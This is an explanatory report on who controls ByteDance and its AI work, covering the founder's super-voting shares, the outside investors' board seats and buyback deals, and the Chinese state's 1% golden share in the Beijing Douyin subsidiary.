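# Who controls ByteDance and its AI: the founder's votes, the investors and the Chinese state's 1% stake

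## ByteDance's companies, its shareholders and the founder's votes

ByteDance is a Chinese internet and artificial intelligence company headquartered in Beijing. Zhang Yiming and Liang Rubo founded it in March 2012. Its products include the short-video apps Douyin (for China) and TikTok (for other countries), the news app Toutiao and the AI chatbot Doubao. A research division called Seed develops its foundation models, the large general-purpose models that products like Doubao run on.

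ByteDance has never listed its shares, so it doesn't have to disclose its shareholders or their voting rules. Outsiders piece together who controls it from court filings, a chart on the company's website, Chinese company registers and press reports, many of which cite unnamed sources. Three parties have some claim to control: Zhang, the founder, holds shares with extra votes, outside investors own most of the equity, and a state-owned company holds 1% of one mainland subsidiary. These stakes are in different companies, and much of the confusion about ByteDance comes from mixing the companies up.

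### The chain of companies

The group's parent is ByteDance Ltd, a holding company registered in the Cayman Islands. Zhang, the employees and the outside investors all hold their shares in this company. In its *Petitioners Emergency Motion for Injunction* (2024), a filing in its US court case, TikTok stated that the Chinese government has no stake in ByteDance Ltd, "directly or indirectly". TikTok had a strong interest in stressing this, and the statement covers only the parent. The state's 1% stake is in a company several levels below it.

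ByteDance published a chart of the group in March 2023, days before TikTok's chief executive testified to the US Congress. Oreskovic (2023), in *ByteDance releases first public update to corporate structure since 2020*, describes it. ByteDance Ltd had seven direct subsidiaries as of 2 February 2023. One was TikTok Ltd, with its own companies in the United States, Singapore and Britain. Another was Douyin Group, registered in Hong Kong, and this was the only direct link to mainland China in the chart. Filling in one mainland company from other accounts, the Chinese side of the group looks like this:

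| Company | Registered in | Who holds or controls it |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance Ltd | Cayman Islands | Zhang, employees and outside investors own the shares |
| Douyin Group (HK) Ltd | Hong Kong | ByteDance Ltd owns it |
| Douyin Vision Co. | Mainland China | Douyin Group owns all of it |
| Beijing Douyin Information Service ("Beijing Douyin") | Mainland China | State-owned enterprises own 1%; contracts give the group control |

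Beijing Douyin, which holds the licences for Douyin and Toutiao, is the group's original company, founded in 2012. It was called Beijing ByteDance Technology until 2022, when the group replaced "ByteDance" with "Douyin" in the names of several of its Chinese companies. EqualOcean, a business news site, found the changes in the Hong Kong registry and on Tianyancha, a Chinese service that tracks company registrations.

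The old name caused confusion in Washington, where a House committee treated Beijing ByteDance Technology as interchangeable with ByteDance Ltd. in its memo for the 2023 hearing. A ByteDance spokesperson told Oreskovic that the Beijing company "is not and had never been the parent company". Anyone who confuses the two will mistake a state holding in one subsidiary for a state holding in the whole group.

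In January 2026 the American part of TikTok moved out of this chain and into a new joint venture. ByteDance kept 19.9% of the venture, and Oracle, Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX took 15% each.

### Control by contract

Chinese law restricts foreign investment in internet companies, but ByteDance raised most of its money abroad. *Who Really Owns ByteDance?* (Reale and Bingham, 2020) describes how the group got around the restriction. Corporate records showed that Zhang controlled most of the shares in the Chinese-registered company, while a series of companies in Hong Kong and the Cayman Islands took in the foreign capital.

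A variable interest entity (VIE) connects the two sides. This is a Chinese company that a foreign-registered parent controls through contracts instead of owning its shares. The arrangement usually works as follows.

- The offshore parent sets up a mainland company that it owns outright. This company can employ people and sell services, but it cannot hold the restricted licences.
- A second mainland company holds the licences. On the register its owners are Chinese, often the founder.
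- The licence holder pays most of its profit to the foreign-owned company as fees for technology and services.
- The registered owners sign over their votes to the foreign-owned company and give it an option to buy their shares if the law ever allows that.
- They also pledge the shares to it as security, so that it has a claim on them if the owners break the other contracts.

The parent receives the profits and makes the decisions, while a Chinese owner remains on the register. However, the parent's rights are only contractual. If the registered owners refused to honour the contracts, or a Chinese court declined to enforce them, the Cayman parent's shareholders would have no shares in the licence holder to fall back on. This risk matters for ByteDance because around 80% of its revenue came from within China, according to *TikTok is mostly owned by Americans*, The China Project's 2023 survey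 of its ownership.

ByteDance's contracts are private, but the share pledge, which covers another mainland company, Douyin Co., appears in public records. Accounts of what happened in January 2023 differ. According to The China Project, Zhang's 99% stake in Douyin Co. was pledged to Douyin Vision, the foreign-owned company in the table above. *Douyin's Road to De-Byteisation*, by the US attorney Liu, says that Zhang transferred his whole stake (98.8%) on 19 January to a newly formed company, Xiamen Xingchen Qidian Technology, which signed the pledge with Douyin Vision. Liu adds that there had been no earlier pledge, so the VIE structure was only half built until then.

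Liu's account is more detailed but not careful. It calls Douyin Co. a wholly foreign-owned enterprise, then lists private individuals as its shareholders. In both accounts, though, the pledge is made to Douyin Vision and, through it, to the Hong Kong company and the Cayman parent above it.

Neither source names the registered holder of the other 99% of Beijing Douyin. It is most likely Douyin Co. If so, a pledge over Douyin Co. would also secure Beijing Douyin, which would fit the contractual link in ByteDance's chart. The last known registered owner in the chain would then be the Xiamen company, whose shareholders Liu does not identify. This gap is less serious than it looks, because VIE contracts are designed to leave the registered owners with very little to decide. When news of Zhang's exit from Douyin Co. came out, ByteDance denied that control had changed, according to a Yahoo Finance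 headline cited by The China Project.

### Who owns the parent

The best figures for who owns ByteDance Ltd come from the company's own lawyers. TikTok and ByteDance's *Petition for Review of Constitutionality* (2024), filed on 7 May 2024, challenged the US law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok or face a ban. Fortune's *TikTok’s lawsuit against the U.S.* reports the split of shares that ByteDance gave in the lawsuit: Zhang owned 21%, global institutions 58% and employees 21%.

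Outsiders cannot check these numbers, but they are close to earlier ones. The Financial Times put the split in November 2021 at 60% for global investors, 20% for employees and 20% for Zhang and Liang together. TikTok's chief executive later told Congress that Zhang held around 20%.

The 2024 split is the latest that ByteDance is known to have given. Share buybacks will have changed it only slightly since. The Information's *ByteDance to Buy Back Shares at $400 Billion Valuation*, from November 2026, cites a letter to shareholders about a plan to buy up to $6 billion of shares from existing investors. At that valuation, $6 billion is 1.5% of the company. If ByteDance cancelled all those shares and Zhang sold none, a 21% holding would become 21.3%.

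### How 21% of the shares can carry most of the votes

The institutions own nearly three times as much of ByteDance as Zhang does, but they cannot outvote him because his shares carry more votes each than ordinary shares. The Information, in a chart of ByteDance's leadership last updated in March 2025, reports that Zhang "holds super-voting shares that give him control over the company". Super-voting shares normally have the same claim on profits as ordinary shares, and founders use them to raise money without giving up control.

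Zhang is commonly said to have "over 50%" of the votes. The best source for this is a March 2024 Reuters explainer on ByteDance's ownership, not a filing. ByteDance has not published how many votes each of Zhang's shares carries.

The arithmetic does show what the figure requires. Suppose that Zhang's 21% carries *k* votes a share and that every other share carries one. Then:

Zhang's share of the votes = 0.21*k* / (0.21*k* + 0.79)

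This exceeds one half when 0.21*k* is greater than 0.79, which means *k* must be above about 3.8. The table gives some other values as illustrations, since the true ratio is not public.

| Votes per Zhang share (*k*) | Zhang's votes | Institutions' votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 58% |
| 3.8 | 50% | 37% |
| 5 | 57% | 32% |
| 10 | 73% | 20% |
| 20 | 84% | 12% |

Founder-controlled American technology companies commonly give the founder's shares ten votes each. With that ratio, Zhang would have nearly three quarters of the votes, and the institutions would have a fifth, despite holding 58% of the equity. Zhang's holding could fall to about 9% of the equity before he lost his majority.

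The simple model may overstate how many votes per share Zhang needs for a majority. Employees often hold options or unvested awards, which carry no votes until they turn into shares. If none of the employees' 21% voted, Zhang would need only 2.8 votes a share. The model could also understate the number, for instance if Liang or another early holder has super-voting shares too.

Holding "over 50%" of the votes is enough for Zhang to win ordinary votes and block special resolutions, but it may not be enough to change the company's rules alone. Cayman company law requires two thirds of the votes cast for a special resolution, which shareholders need to change a company's articles (its internal constitution) or approve a merger. In the example, Zhang reaches two thirds at about 7.5 votes a share.

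### Zhang's titles

Zhang has held no formal post at ByteDance Ltd since November 2021. In May 2021 Zhang told staff that Liang, a college roommate who was then head of human resources, would take over as chief executive by the end of the year. At the time, Zhang planned to stay on the board and work on long-term strategy, corporate culture and social responsibility, according to *HR Chief Liang Rubo to Lead ByteDance After Zhang Yiming Steps Down* (Lv, 2021).

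Zhang also gave up his board seat that November. In Bloomberg's *ByteDance Founder Zhang Exits Board as Challenges Mount*, a person familiar with the matter said that Zhang had stepped down as chairman and that Liang had replaced him on the five-member board. The same person expected Zhang to stay involved in longer-term strategy. In Qu and Feng's *ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming quits company board, but remains powerful*, a source specified that the seat was on the Cayman company's board. ByteDance declined to comment to either outlet.

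Some reference pages still call Zhang chairman. ByteDance may have contributed to the error, because an outdated page on its website describes him as "Founder, CEO, and Chairman of the Board". ByteDance's main company page now lists Liang as chairman and Arthur Dantchik, William Ford, Xavier Niel and Neil Shen as the other directors, and the same five were still in place in November 2026. The Information's chart shows the same board, with Zhang holding neither an executive title nor a seat. A TikTok representative also told a Canadian parliamentary committee, apparently speaking of Zhang, that "he is no longer the CEO or on the board", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

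Liang therefore holds both of the top posts. Twelve executives reported to Liang in March 2025, TikTok's chief executive among them.

### What the votes allow without a seat

In a typical Cayman company, a simple majority of votes at a shareholders' meeting can elect and remove directors, and the directors appoint the chief executive. With most of the votes, Zhang could replace a board that refused to do what he wanted, and have the new board replace Liang. Because the directors know this, the power can influence their decisions even if Zhang never uses it.

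Some time after Zhang's exit, Zhou and Feng of the South China Morning Post reported, citing two unnamed people, that shareholders had voted at an extraordinary meeting to add four seats to ByteDance's board, for a total of nine. Later lists of directors have only five names, so ByteDance seems to have left the new seats empty or dropped the plan.

Control of ByteDance Ltd's board extends to the companies below it. The board decides how ByteDance Ltd votes its shares in Douyin Group, and Douyin Group decides how to vote its shares in Douyin Vision. In mainland China, the shareholders of a limited liability company appoint and remove its directors (Holthuis and Chen, *Corporate Governance*, 2025). If Douyin Vision has the usual VIE contracts, it can also direct the votes of the 99% of Beijing Douyin that the state does not hold.

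A majority of votes does not give a shareholder complete control of the board. ByteDance Ltd's articles and its agreements with investors are private, but such agreements often reserve board seats for particular investors. Where they do, a majority vote is not enough to remove that investor's director. Directors also owe their duties to the company, not to the shareholder who elected them.

A shareholder also lacks an officer's powers. Zhang cannot vote at a board meeting, sign a contract for ByteDance, approve a budget or give a binding order to an employee. If Zhang wants a model trained or a data centre built, someone with a formal position has to make the decision. Staff may well follow the founder's wishes anyway, but that is informal influence, which company charts don't show.

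## What the outside investors own and what they can demand

The institutions that own most of ByteDance Ltd cannot outvote Zhang, but the company's outside investors have some seats on the board and some contracts that let them sell their shares back to the company.

### The main investors

Susquehanna International Group (SIG), a Pennsylvania trading firm, was the first institution to back ByteDance. It invested in early 2012, when Toutiao was only a concept Zhang had drawn on napkins, according to Bloomberg's *Top ByteDance Investor to Weigh $500 Million Stake Sale* (2021). The usual figure for SIG's stake, 15%, comes from an October 2020 Wall Street Journal story. Maloney (2024) still put it at about 15% in *The biggest donor in the 2024 election holds a $15 billion stake*.

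HongShan (HSG), formerly the China arm of the American venture firm Sequoia Capital, owns just over 11% of ByteDance, according to Private Equity Wire's *HSG continuation fund to value ByteDance at up to $370bn*. ION Analytics, a financial news service, lists the three largest groups of shareholders as SIG, HongShan, and the founders and employees.

General Atlantic, a New York investment firm, invested in 2017, when ByteDance was worth about $20 billion. The size of its stake is not public. Maloney also names KKR and SoftBank as investors, citing the data provider PitchBook. Press accounts usually date their investments to a 2018 funding round.

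| Investor | First invested | Stake in ByteDance Ltd | Director on the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | 2012 | About 15% (press estimate, 2020 and 2024) | Arthur Dantchik |
| HongShan | By 2016 | Just over 11% (press estimate, 2026) | Neil Shen |
| General Atlantic | 2017 | Undisclosed | William Ford |
| KKR | 2018, by press accounts | Undisclosed | None |
| SoftBank | 2018, by press accounts | Undisclosed | None |

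If the estimates are right, SIG and HongShan together own about 26% of ByteDance, more than Zhang does, but they have far fewer votes. If Zhang's shares carried ten votes each, the two firms together would have about 9% of the votes.

In November 2025 the venture firm Capital Today bought a block of ByteDance shares from Bank of China Group Investment, an early investor, according to Bloomberg's *ByteDance’s Valuation Soars to $480 Billion in Share Auction* (2025). The Chinese state controls Bank of China. The stake held before the sale is hard to reconcile with TikTok's statement to a US court in 2024 that the Chinese government had no direct or indirect stake in ByteDance, unless TikTok did not count a state-owned bank as part of the government. The block was less than 0.1% of ByteDance, too small to affect control of the company.

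### Board seats and consent rights

Dantchik, Ford and Shen hold three of the five seats on the parent's board. The other two directors are Liang and Xavier Niel, the founder of the French telecom company Iliad. If the board decides by simple majority, as most do, the three investor directors could together block a budget or a loan that Liang wanted. They also see plans and accounts that ByteDance doesn't publish.

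The three directors might not win a dispute with Zhang, who may have the votes to replace them. They come from separate firms, which invested at different prices and may want to sell at different times. There is no public record of the directors voting as a bloc.

Investors in private companies often negotiate consent rights too, which require the company to get their approval for steps such as issuing a new class of shares or selling the business. ByteDance has not published any such rights. In 2022 it called a special shareholder meeting about its first buyback from investors, worth up to $3 billion. Some small shareholders objected to the price, which was about a quarter below the peak of a year earlier. *TikTok owner ByteDance approves US$3 billion share buy-back, its first for investors*, in the South China Morning Post, cites one unnamed source as saying that the meeting endorsed the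 buyback anyway. The small shareholders either had no veto or chose not to use it.

### Selling to someone else

An investor who dislikes what ByteDance is doing can sell its shares to another investor, though investors tend to sell for more ordinary reasons. General Atlantic was arranging to sell part of its stake in February 2026 because some of its funds were nearing the end of their terms, according to The Standard's *ByteDance valued at 550 billion in proposed share sale by General Atlantic*, a Reuters story that cites two unnamed sources.

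HongShan also had funds reaching maturity, and it set up a continuation fund, which buys holdings from a firm's older funds so that clients can cash out while the firm keeps managing the shares. HongShan had raised $3 billion for it by May 2026, according to Caproasia's *China $55 Billion Venture Capital & Private Equity Firm HongShan Capital Group* (2026). Even if all of that went into ByteDance shares, it would buy less than 1% of the company, so most of HongShan's 11% probably stayed in the older funds.

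These sales let investors cash out but give them little leverage. When one outside holder sells shares to another, ByteDance neither pays nor receives anything, and Zhang's votes don't change.

### The November 2026 letter

ByteDance can also buy shares itself, as it proposed in the November 2026 letter to shareholders that The Information saw. People who had reviewed the proposal gave more details in The Business Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance plans US$6 billion buyback at US$400 billion valuation* (2026). ByteDance did not respond to requests for comment. The letter had three parts:

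1. ByteDance offered investors $241.35 a share, 20% more than a year earlier, for up to $6 billion of shares.
2. It proposed a four-year extension, to 11 December 2030, of its deadline to either go public or give outside shareholders the right to sell back their entire stakes.
3. It described a plan to give employees in its AI division 300 million shares that track the value of the AI business.

The buyback is small for a company of this size. At $241.35 a share, ByteDance would buy about 25 million of its roughly 1.66 billion shares, or 1.5%. The institutions' 58% would be worth $232 billion at the same price. If they all tried to sell their whole stakes, ByteDance could buy only about one in 39 of their shares.

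ByteDance has made such offers repeatedly since its plans to go public stalled. The table combines figures from Caixin's *ByteDance to Buy Back $3 Billion of Shares After IPO Stalls* (2022) and The Star's *TikTok owner ByteDance offers to buy back US$5 billion* (2023). The 2025 share price comes from 钛媒体's *字节跳动4000亿估值回购*, a contributed column on a Chinese technology site.

| Buyback | Price per share | Value of the whole company |
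|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Just under $177 | $300 billion |
| December 2023 | About $160 | $268 billion |
| 2025 | $200.41 | Just over $330 billion |
| November 2026 | $241.35 | About $400 billion |

Staff got the same price as investors this time. In October ByteDance offered to buy back options from current and former employees at $241.35 before tax, according to 凤凰网科技's *字节跳动开启新一轮期权回购* (2026), a Chinese news report on a leaked all-staff letter.

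### Why the buyback price is below $550 billion

General Atlantic's planned sale valued ByteDance at $550 billion, almost 40% more than the buyback did nine months later. A similar gap existed a year earlier, when Capital Today paid a price that implied $480 billion while ByteDance's buyback implied about $330 billion, so the two later prices don't show that ByteDance lost $150 billion of value over those nine months.

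The prices come from different kinds of transaction. ByteDance sets the buyback price and, as the buyer, has a reason to keep it low. Private sales can involve very small blocks, where one keen bidder can raise the price. The block that Capital Today bought was first offered for roughly $200 million, at a $360 billion valuation, and bidding raised the valuation to $480 billion.

The $550 billion figure is also weaker evidence than a completed trade. It matched General Atlantic's internal valuation of its own holding, and no public report confirms that the sale closed. Sellers don't always get their asking price. In 2021, SIG failed to sell about $500 million of shares at a valuation above $400 billion and lowered its price. But Caproasia (2026) reported in July that the Hong Kong firm Primavera was selling ByteDance shares to a continuation fund at a $600 billion valuation, so General Atlantic's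 price was not an outlier.

The gap suggests that an investor who can find a private buyer should hesitate before accepting ByteDance's offer, but it is weak evidence of what the whole company would be worth on a stock exchange.

### The sell-back right

The second part of the letter matters more for control. A sell-back right lets an investor make the company buy back the investor's shares if it has not gone public by a set date. Since ByteDance proposed to move the date by four years to 11 December 2030, the existing deadline must be 11 December 2026, about four weeks after news of the letter came out. ByteDance had to ask its investors to accept the change, which implies that it can't move the date alone. The number of investors who must agree is not public. By early December there was no public report that they had accepted.

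How much power the right gives investors depends on the price ByteDance would have to pay, which is also unknown. Contracts of this kind often promise investors their original money back plus interest, but some promise market value, which gives a very different price.

- **Cost plus interest.** Venture investors have put more than $8 billion into ByteDance in total, according to The Information. With interest at 8% a year for ten years (an assumption, for illustration), this comes to about $17 billion. ByteDance could probably afford that, but hardly anyone would ask for it, because the same shares are worth more than ten times as much to other buyers.
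- **Market value.** At the buyback price, the institutions' shares would cost $232 billion. This is nearly five times the $48 billion that Reuters said ByteDance's profit for 2025 could reach. ByteDance could not pay it all at once, and Cayman law restricts a company from buying back shares when this would leave it unable to pay its debts.

The right might also expire if investors wait too long. In China, investors have six months to use the right if their contract sets no time limit (Chen and Gao, *Venture Capital 2025*, 2025). ByteDance Ltd is a Cayman company, so its agreements may follow other rules.

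ByteDance's request for an extension is some evidence that the right gives investors real power over the company. But a company might want to postpone even a right that nobody would use, because a possible obligation to buy back more than half of its shares would look bad in its accounts, especially to banks deciding whether to lend it money.

### Tracking shares for the AI staff

Tracking shares follow the value of one division instead of the whole company. An engineer with ordinary ByteDance shares gains when TikTok sells more advertising, even if the models they work on are mediocre. With tracking shares, the gain depends on the AI business. 邓 and 张 (2026), in *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线*, report that Seed employees already have their own incentive scheme, "Doubao shares" (豆包股), which may or may not be the same as the tracking shares.

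The planned 300 million tracking shares can't be compared with the parent's roughly 1.66 billion ordinary shares, because tracking shares represent portions of the AI business's value, not the parent's. If ByteDance divided the AI business into 3 billion tracking shares, the staff would get 10% of its value, and if it divided it into 30 billion, they would get 1%. Neither the total number of tracking shares nor a value for the AI business is public.

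The plan reduces the outside investors' share of the AI gains, because they own the parent and some of those gains would go to staff instead. It need not affect who controls ByteDance, since tracking shares often carry no votes, but the terms of these shares are not known.

### Who pays for the AI spending

Investors would have strong bargaining power if ByteDance needed their money to build AI, but at present it does not seem to. 邓 and 张 cite a Bloomberg report from May 2026 that management was considering, but had not approved, capital spending of $70 billion for 2026 and $100 billion for 2027, the latter about four times the 2025 level. The total that venture investors have put into ByteDance, by The Information's count, would cover about six weeks of spending at $70 billion a year.

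Profits and bank loans are the more likely sources of funding. *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia's second-biggest loan this year* (Dina, 2026) reports that ByteDance lined up a $29.6 billion loan in September 2026. ByteDance first asked for $20 billion, and banks offered more than $30 billion. The loan would run for three years, with an option to extend it to five, at 0.68 percentage points above a benchmark US interest rate, down from 0.85 points on ByteDance's previous offshore loan. The banks had not yet signed when Dina wrote. The loan is officially for general corporate use, not specifically for AI.

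The column on 钛媒体 puts profit for the first half of 2026 at about $20 billion, without giving a source. At that rate, ByteDance would make about $40 billion for the year and need another $30 billion to cover a $70 billion budget, which is almost exactly the size of the loan. This estimate is rough because profit is not the same as cash, and ByteDance also has savings.

A $100 billion budget for 2027 would be harder to cover, because at the same level of profit the shortfall would be $60 billion. ByteDance might have to borrow again or issue new shares, and the banks or new investors could then set conditions. If the sell-back right pays market value, ByteDance would also have to pay any investors who used it from the same cash that funds the data centres.

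### How hard the investors can push

There are good reasons to see the investors as passive holders. They can't outvote Zhang, ByteDance is paying them instead of asking them for more money, and those who want to leave can sell. The same column reports, again without a source, that in May 2026 the board concluded ByteDance was unlikely to go public soon because its valuation would keep rising. If so, the investors' directors may be content to wait for a listing.

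The argument that the investors have real bargaining power rests mainly on the deadline. ByteDance needs their agreement to move it, and they could ask for a larger buyback, a firmer promise to list or something else in return. The $6 billion offer, which came in the same letter, may itself be meant to win their agreement. The argument is plausible if the right entitles them to market value and weak if it entitles them only to cost plus interest. Either way, they would most naturally demand cash or a listing, and neither demand requires them to take a view on how ByteDance trains its models.

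No public report describes an outside investor changing a decision about AI or safety at ByteDance. This is only limited evidence that none has, because three investor directors attend board meetings, which are private. The best-documented case of an investor's influence concerns TikTok. Jeff Yass, a co-founder of SIG with a personal stake worth $15 billion, was the biggest donor of the 2024 US election cycle when Maloney wrote. The Club for Growth, a conservative group Yass helps fund, sent former Trump aide Kellyanne Conway to lobby lawmakers against the bill to force a sale of TikTok.

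## The Chinese state's 1% stake in Beijing Douyin

In April 2021, Chinese state-owned bodies bought a 1% stake in Beijing Douyin, the ByteDance subsidiary that holds the licences for Douyin and Toutiao. The stake gave the Chinese state a director on the subsidiary's board, whereas the investors' three directors sit on the parent's board.

### Golden shares

A golden share is a small stake, usually held by the state, that carries much greater rights than its size would normally give, such as a board seat or a veto. China officially calls these "special management shares". They have been common in news and content companies since 2015, according to *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023), a Financial Times story in the Irish Times. In 2016 China's media regulator advised state groups to ask for at least 1% of the company, a board seat and the right to review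 content.

The next year the CAC, China's internet regulator, ordered online news services to adopt the system, according to *China's Use of Golden Shares* (2024), a report by the corporate data company Sayari. In 2017 platforms also began to need a licence to distribute news. One unnamed source in a Reuters story carried by Euronews (2021) said officials implied that accepting a golden share would help a company get a licence.

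The rights attached to state stakes differ between companies, so ByteDance's terms can't be inferred from those of other companies. The state's 1% stake in a Weibo subsidiary carries a veto over certain matters, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Asia Business Daily's *Securing Shares and Appointing Directors*, but the video company Kuaishou has said that its state shareholder has no veto.

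### The deal of April 2021

The buyer was WangTouZhongWen (Beijing) Technology, and the register dates its stake to 30 April 2021. (English accounts sometimes translate the name, so the same company also appears as "Online Investment Chinese" or "Internet Investment Chinese".) BusinessLIVE's *Beijing tightens grip with 1% stake and seat on board* (2021), a Bloomberg story, takes the names of its three owners from the registry service Tianyancha:

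- the China Internet Investment Fund, which the CAC controls
- China Media Group, the national broadcaster, which the Communist Party controls
- the investment arm of Beijing's city government.

Many accounts mention only the CAC's fund. The China Project, for example, says that the fund owns the 1%, and The Asia Business Daily says that a CAC fund owns all of the buyer. Of the three owners, the CAC is the most important for ByteDance because it also regulates the company, but it shares the stake with a broadcaster and a city government.

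WangTouZhongWen paid RMB 2 million, about $309,000, according to KrASIA's *Chinese government builds stake in unit of TikTok-owner ByteDance*, a Nikkei Asia story. At the same time, the subsidiary increased its registered capital, the sum that shareholders commit to put in, from RMB 10 million to RMB 200 million. The state bodies' payment is exactly 1% of the new total, so they paid no premium over face value. The holders of the other 99% must have committed a further RMB 188 million.

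At that price, the company with Douyin's licences would be worth about $31 million. In the same year, SIG was trying to sell shares in the parent at a valuation above $400 billion. The stake mattered because of the rights attached to the shares, which may be worth little as an investment because most of the licence holder's profit in a VIE structure is paid out as fees. The low price therefore isn't good evidence that ByteDance gave away something valuable.

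According to only one unnamed source in the Reuters story, ByteDance had agreed to the arrangement in late 2019, about a year and a half before the registration. If the source is right, the agreement came before Trump ordered the sale of TikTok in August 2020, and the news licence is a better explanation for the deal than the sale order. Toutiao got its licence within two years of the agreement, as three other news apps did after similar deals. Sayari repeats press reports that China bought the stake in response to the Trump administration's attempt to force a sale, and that it wanted to secure control of TikTok's algorithm.

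The stake became public in August 2021, when The Information reported it and ByteDance confirmed it. ByteDance renamed the subsidiary in May 2022, which did not change the state's rights as a shareholder. A person with direct knowledge of the internal discussions told The Information that the aim was to reduce confusion with the offshore parent. Two sources told the Financial Times that the aim was to distance the China business, and the state's director, from ByteDance's global products. Sayari suspects an attempt to hide the link between ByteDance and the state.

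### What the state's director can do

WangTouZhongWen's director was Wu Shugang, a Communist Party official who had run the CAC division that supervises online commentary. Wu's public career had been mostly in propaganda, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government takes minority stake, board seat*.

The best evidence of Wu's powers is the Financial Times story, whose reporters saw the subsidiary's charter and bylaws.

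| Power of the state's director | Document | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on business strategy, investment plans, mergers and the use of profits | Charter | One vote in three |
| Vote on the top three executives and their pay | Charter | One vote in three |
| Approve or refuse a change of editor in chief | Bylaws | Cannot impose a candidate alone |
| Chair the content safety committee, or choose its chair | Bylaws | Covers ByteDance's media platforms in China |
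| Call a board meeting | Bylaws | None reported |

Wu's say over strategy is among the weakest of these powers. The Financial Times notes that the other two directors can outvote Wu on some issues, and strategy is probably one of them. The story also refers to the "group's" top three executives. A subsidiary's charter can't give anyone a vote on who runs its parent, so these are most likely the subsidiary's executives.

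Wu's powers over content are stronger. The editor in chief of a Chinese internet company is in effect its head of censorship. The Financial Times reports that Wu has the right to appoint this person, but the bylaw it quotes is narrower: "Appointing or dismissing the editor in chief requires approval" from the state's director. Wu could therefore block a candidate for editor, or stop the other directors from removing one already in the job.

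The South China Morning Post names three directors besides Wu, which would make a board of four. The charter, the registry data in the Bloomberg story and The Information's report all give a board of three, so the newspaper's list may have included someone who was leaving.

Much less is known about how Wu has used the seat. A source told Reuters in 2021 that Wu had an office in one of ByteDance's Beijing buildings but rarely attended meetings, and that ByteDance usually dealt with the CAC directly, but no documents support this account.

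It is also unclear who holds the stake and the seat today. ByteDance's chart showed state-owned enterprises holding 1% as of February 2023, and Sayari still described both the stake and Wu's appointment in February 2024. WangTouZhongWen could have replaced Wu since then without any announcement.

### The dispute over its reach

ByteDance argues that the stake exists for domestic licensing and has no effect elsewhere. In 2021 a spokesperson told Reuters that the subsidiary "only relates to some of ByteDance's China-market video and information platforms". ByteDance later told the Financial Times that the unit had no "visibility or input" into its global operations. According to one unnamed person in the Bloomberg story, ByteDance negotiated to have the state invest in the Beijing company instead of the holding company. This account is consistent with where the state's stake is held.

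Company law supports ByteDance here, since a director of Beijing Douyin has no vote on the board of ByteDance Ltd or of TikTok's companies. Critics have sometimes weakened their case by getting this wrong. At the March 2023 hearing in Congress, Representative Dan Crenshaw argued that the Chinese government held golden shares in TikTok's parent, according to The Wire China (2023). Asked about such a share, TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, said that the Communist Party had no voting rights in ByteDance, Business Insider India reported. His answer was fair about the parent but did not mention the director at Beijing Douyin.

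The critics' case is stronger when it rests on information and leverage. A director can normally see a company's plans and accounts, and Beijing Douyin is at the centre of the business that earns most of ByteDance's revenue. If the state threatened Douyin's licences, the parent's board would have to listen, even though no state official sits on it. Paul Haswell, a lawyer in Hong Kong, told Yang and Goh that such stakes were turning technology companies into "SOE (state enterprise)-lite type entities".

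Meg Rithmire, a political economist at Harvard Business School, told The China Project that the state can take a stake for several reasons. Sometimes it wants access to information, which "doesn't mean control. It means a seat at the table." In other cases it wants to influence content or steer a company's strategy. Wu's rights seem better suited to getting information and influencing content than to steering strategy, since they are strongest on content and weakest on investment.

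The state does have leverage, but it comes mostly from the licences, which the state could withdraw without owning any shares. Jeffrey Towson, a former Peking University professor, told Nikkei Asia in 2021 that a 1% stake changed little because control of Chinese media "does not require ownership".

### What the US courts found

The litigation over TikTok tested the broader claim that China controls ByteDance. The 2024 sale-or-ban law named ByteDance, so the case against the company didn't depend on proving that a particular shareholding gave China control. For the law to cover any other company, that company would have to be "controlled by a foreign adversary" and the president would have to find that it posed a significant threat to national security.

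A federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (2024), upheld the law that December. On Chinese control, it accepted several kinds of evidence from the US government:

1. Chinese laws require companies to support the national security authorities and give the state access to their data.
2. ByteDance has an internal Communist Party committee through which the state can "exert its will on the company". In 2022 the committee had at least 138 members at the Beijing office, including senior managers, and the company's chief editor led it.
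3. ByteDance and TikTok had censored content outside China in response to Chinese demands. The judges found it striking that TikTok never squarely denied having manipulated content at China's direction.

The US government also admitted that it had no specific intelligence of China coercing TikTok into manipulating content in the United States. The court accepted the government's prediction that TikTok "would try to comply" if China asked. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, relying on the risk to Americans' data.

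The appeals court's findings deserve some trust because ByteDance had lawyers and a strong incentive to rebut them. But the judges gave "great weight" to the government's judgment on national security, so they were asking whether Congress had good enough reasons to act. They did not hold a trial on how ByteDance makes decisions. The U.S. government (2024) put its view more strongly in its Supreme Court brief, quoting an official's claim that Chinese companies "lack meaningful independence" from the state's agenda. The claim covers all Chinese companies, with or without a golden share.

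### Doubao and the Seed models

Wu's seat would matter more for AI if Beijing Douyin ran the Doubao chatbot or developed the Seed models. The accounts of the stake don't identify the legal entity responsible for either. ByteDance's descriptions of Beijing Douyin's business mention Douyin and Toutiao, but they predate Doubao's launch in August 2023.

In August 2026 ByteDance reportedly created a top-level department for AI data and safety, alongside Seed, Douyin and Flow, the department that builds AI apps such as Doubao, according to TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026). The AI teams are therefore not part of the Douyin department. This is only a weak hint about which company employs them, because one company can employ people from several departments.

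ByteDance divides its Chinese assets among several companies. Beijing ByteDance Network Technology, for instance, holds patents on technology used across the group's products, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming relinquishes another corporate role*. The state bought its stake in a different company with a similar name.

Wu's board seat carries a vote on Doubao only if Beijing Douyin, rather than a sister company, provides the chatbot. In that case, Wu or a successor would have one of three votes on Doubao's business plans, and the content safety committee might have a say over its answers. There is less reason to expect Seed's research to be part of Beijing Douyin, because training a model doesn't require a licence to distribute news or video.

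### Powers the state has without the stake

The Chinese state had shown that it could shut down a ByteDance product before it owned any of Beijing Douyin. In April 2018 the broadcasting regulator ordered ByteDance to close Neihan Duanzi, a popular app for jokes and short videos, because of vulgar content. ByteDance closed it permanently. Zhang published an apology the next day and promised to increase content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000 and to strengthen the Party's role in the company.

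The closure is good evidence that the state can impose its decisions on content without a stake, but the stake is still useful. Closing an app is a drastic step taken after users have seen the material. A director who can block the choice of editor in chief can influence content earlier and less drastically, and can ask for information without opening an investigation.

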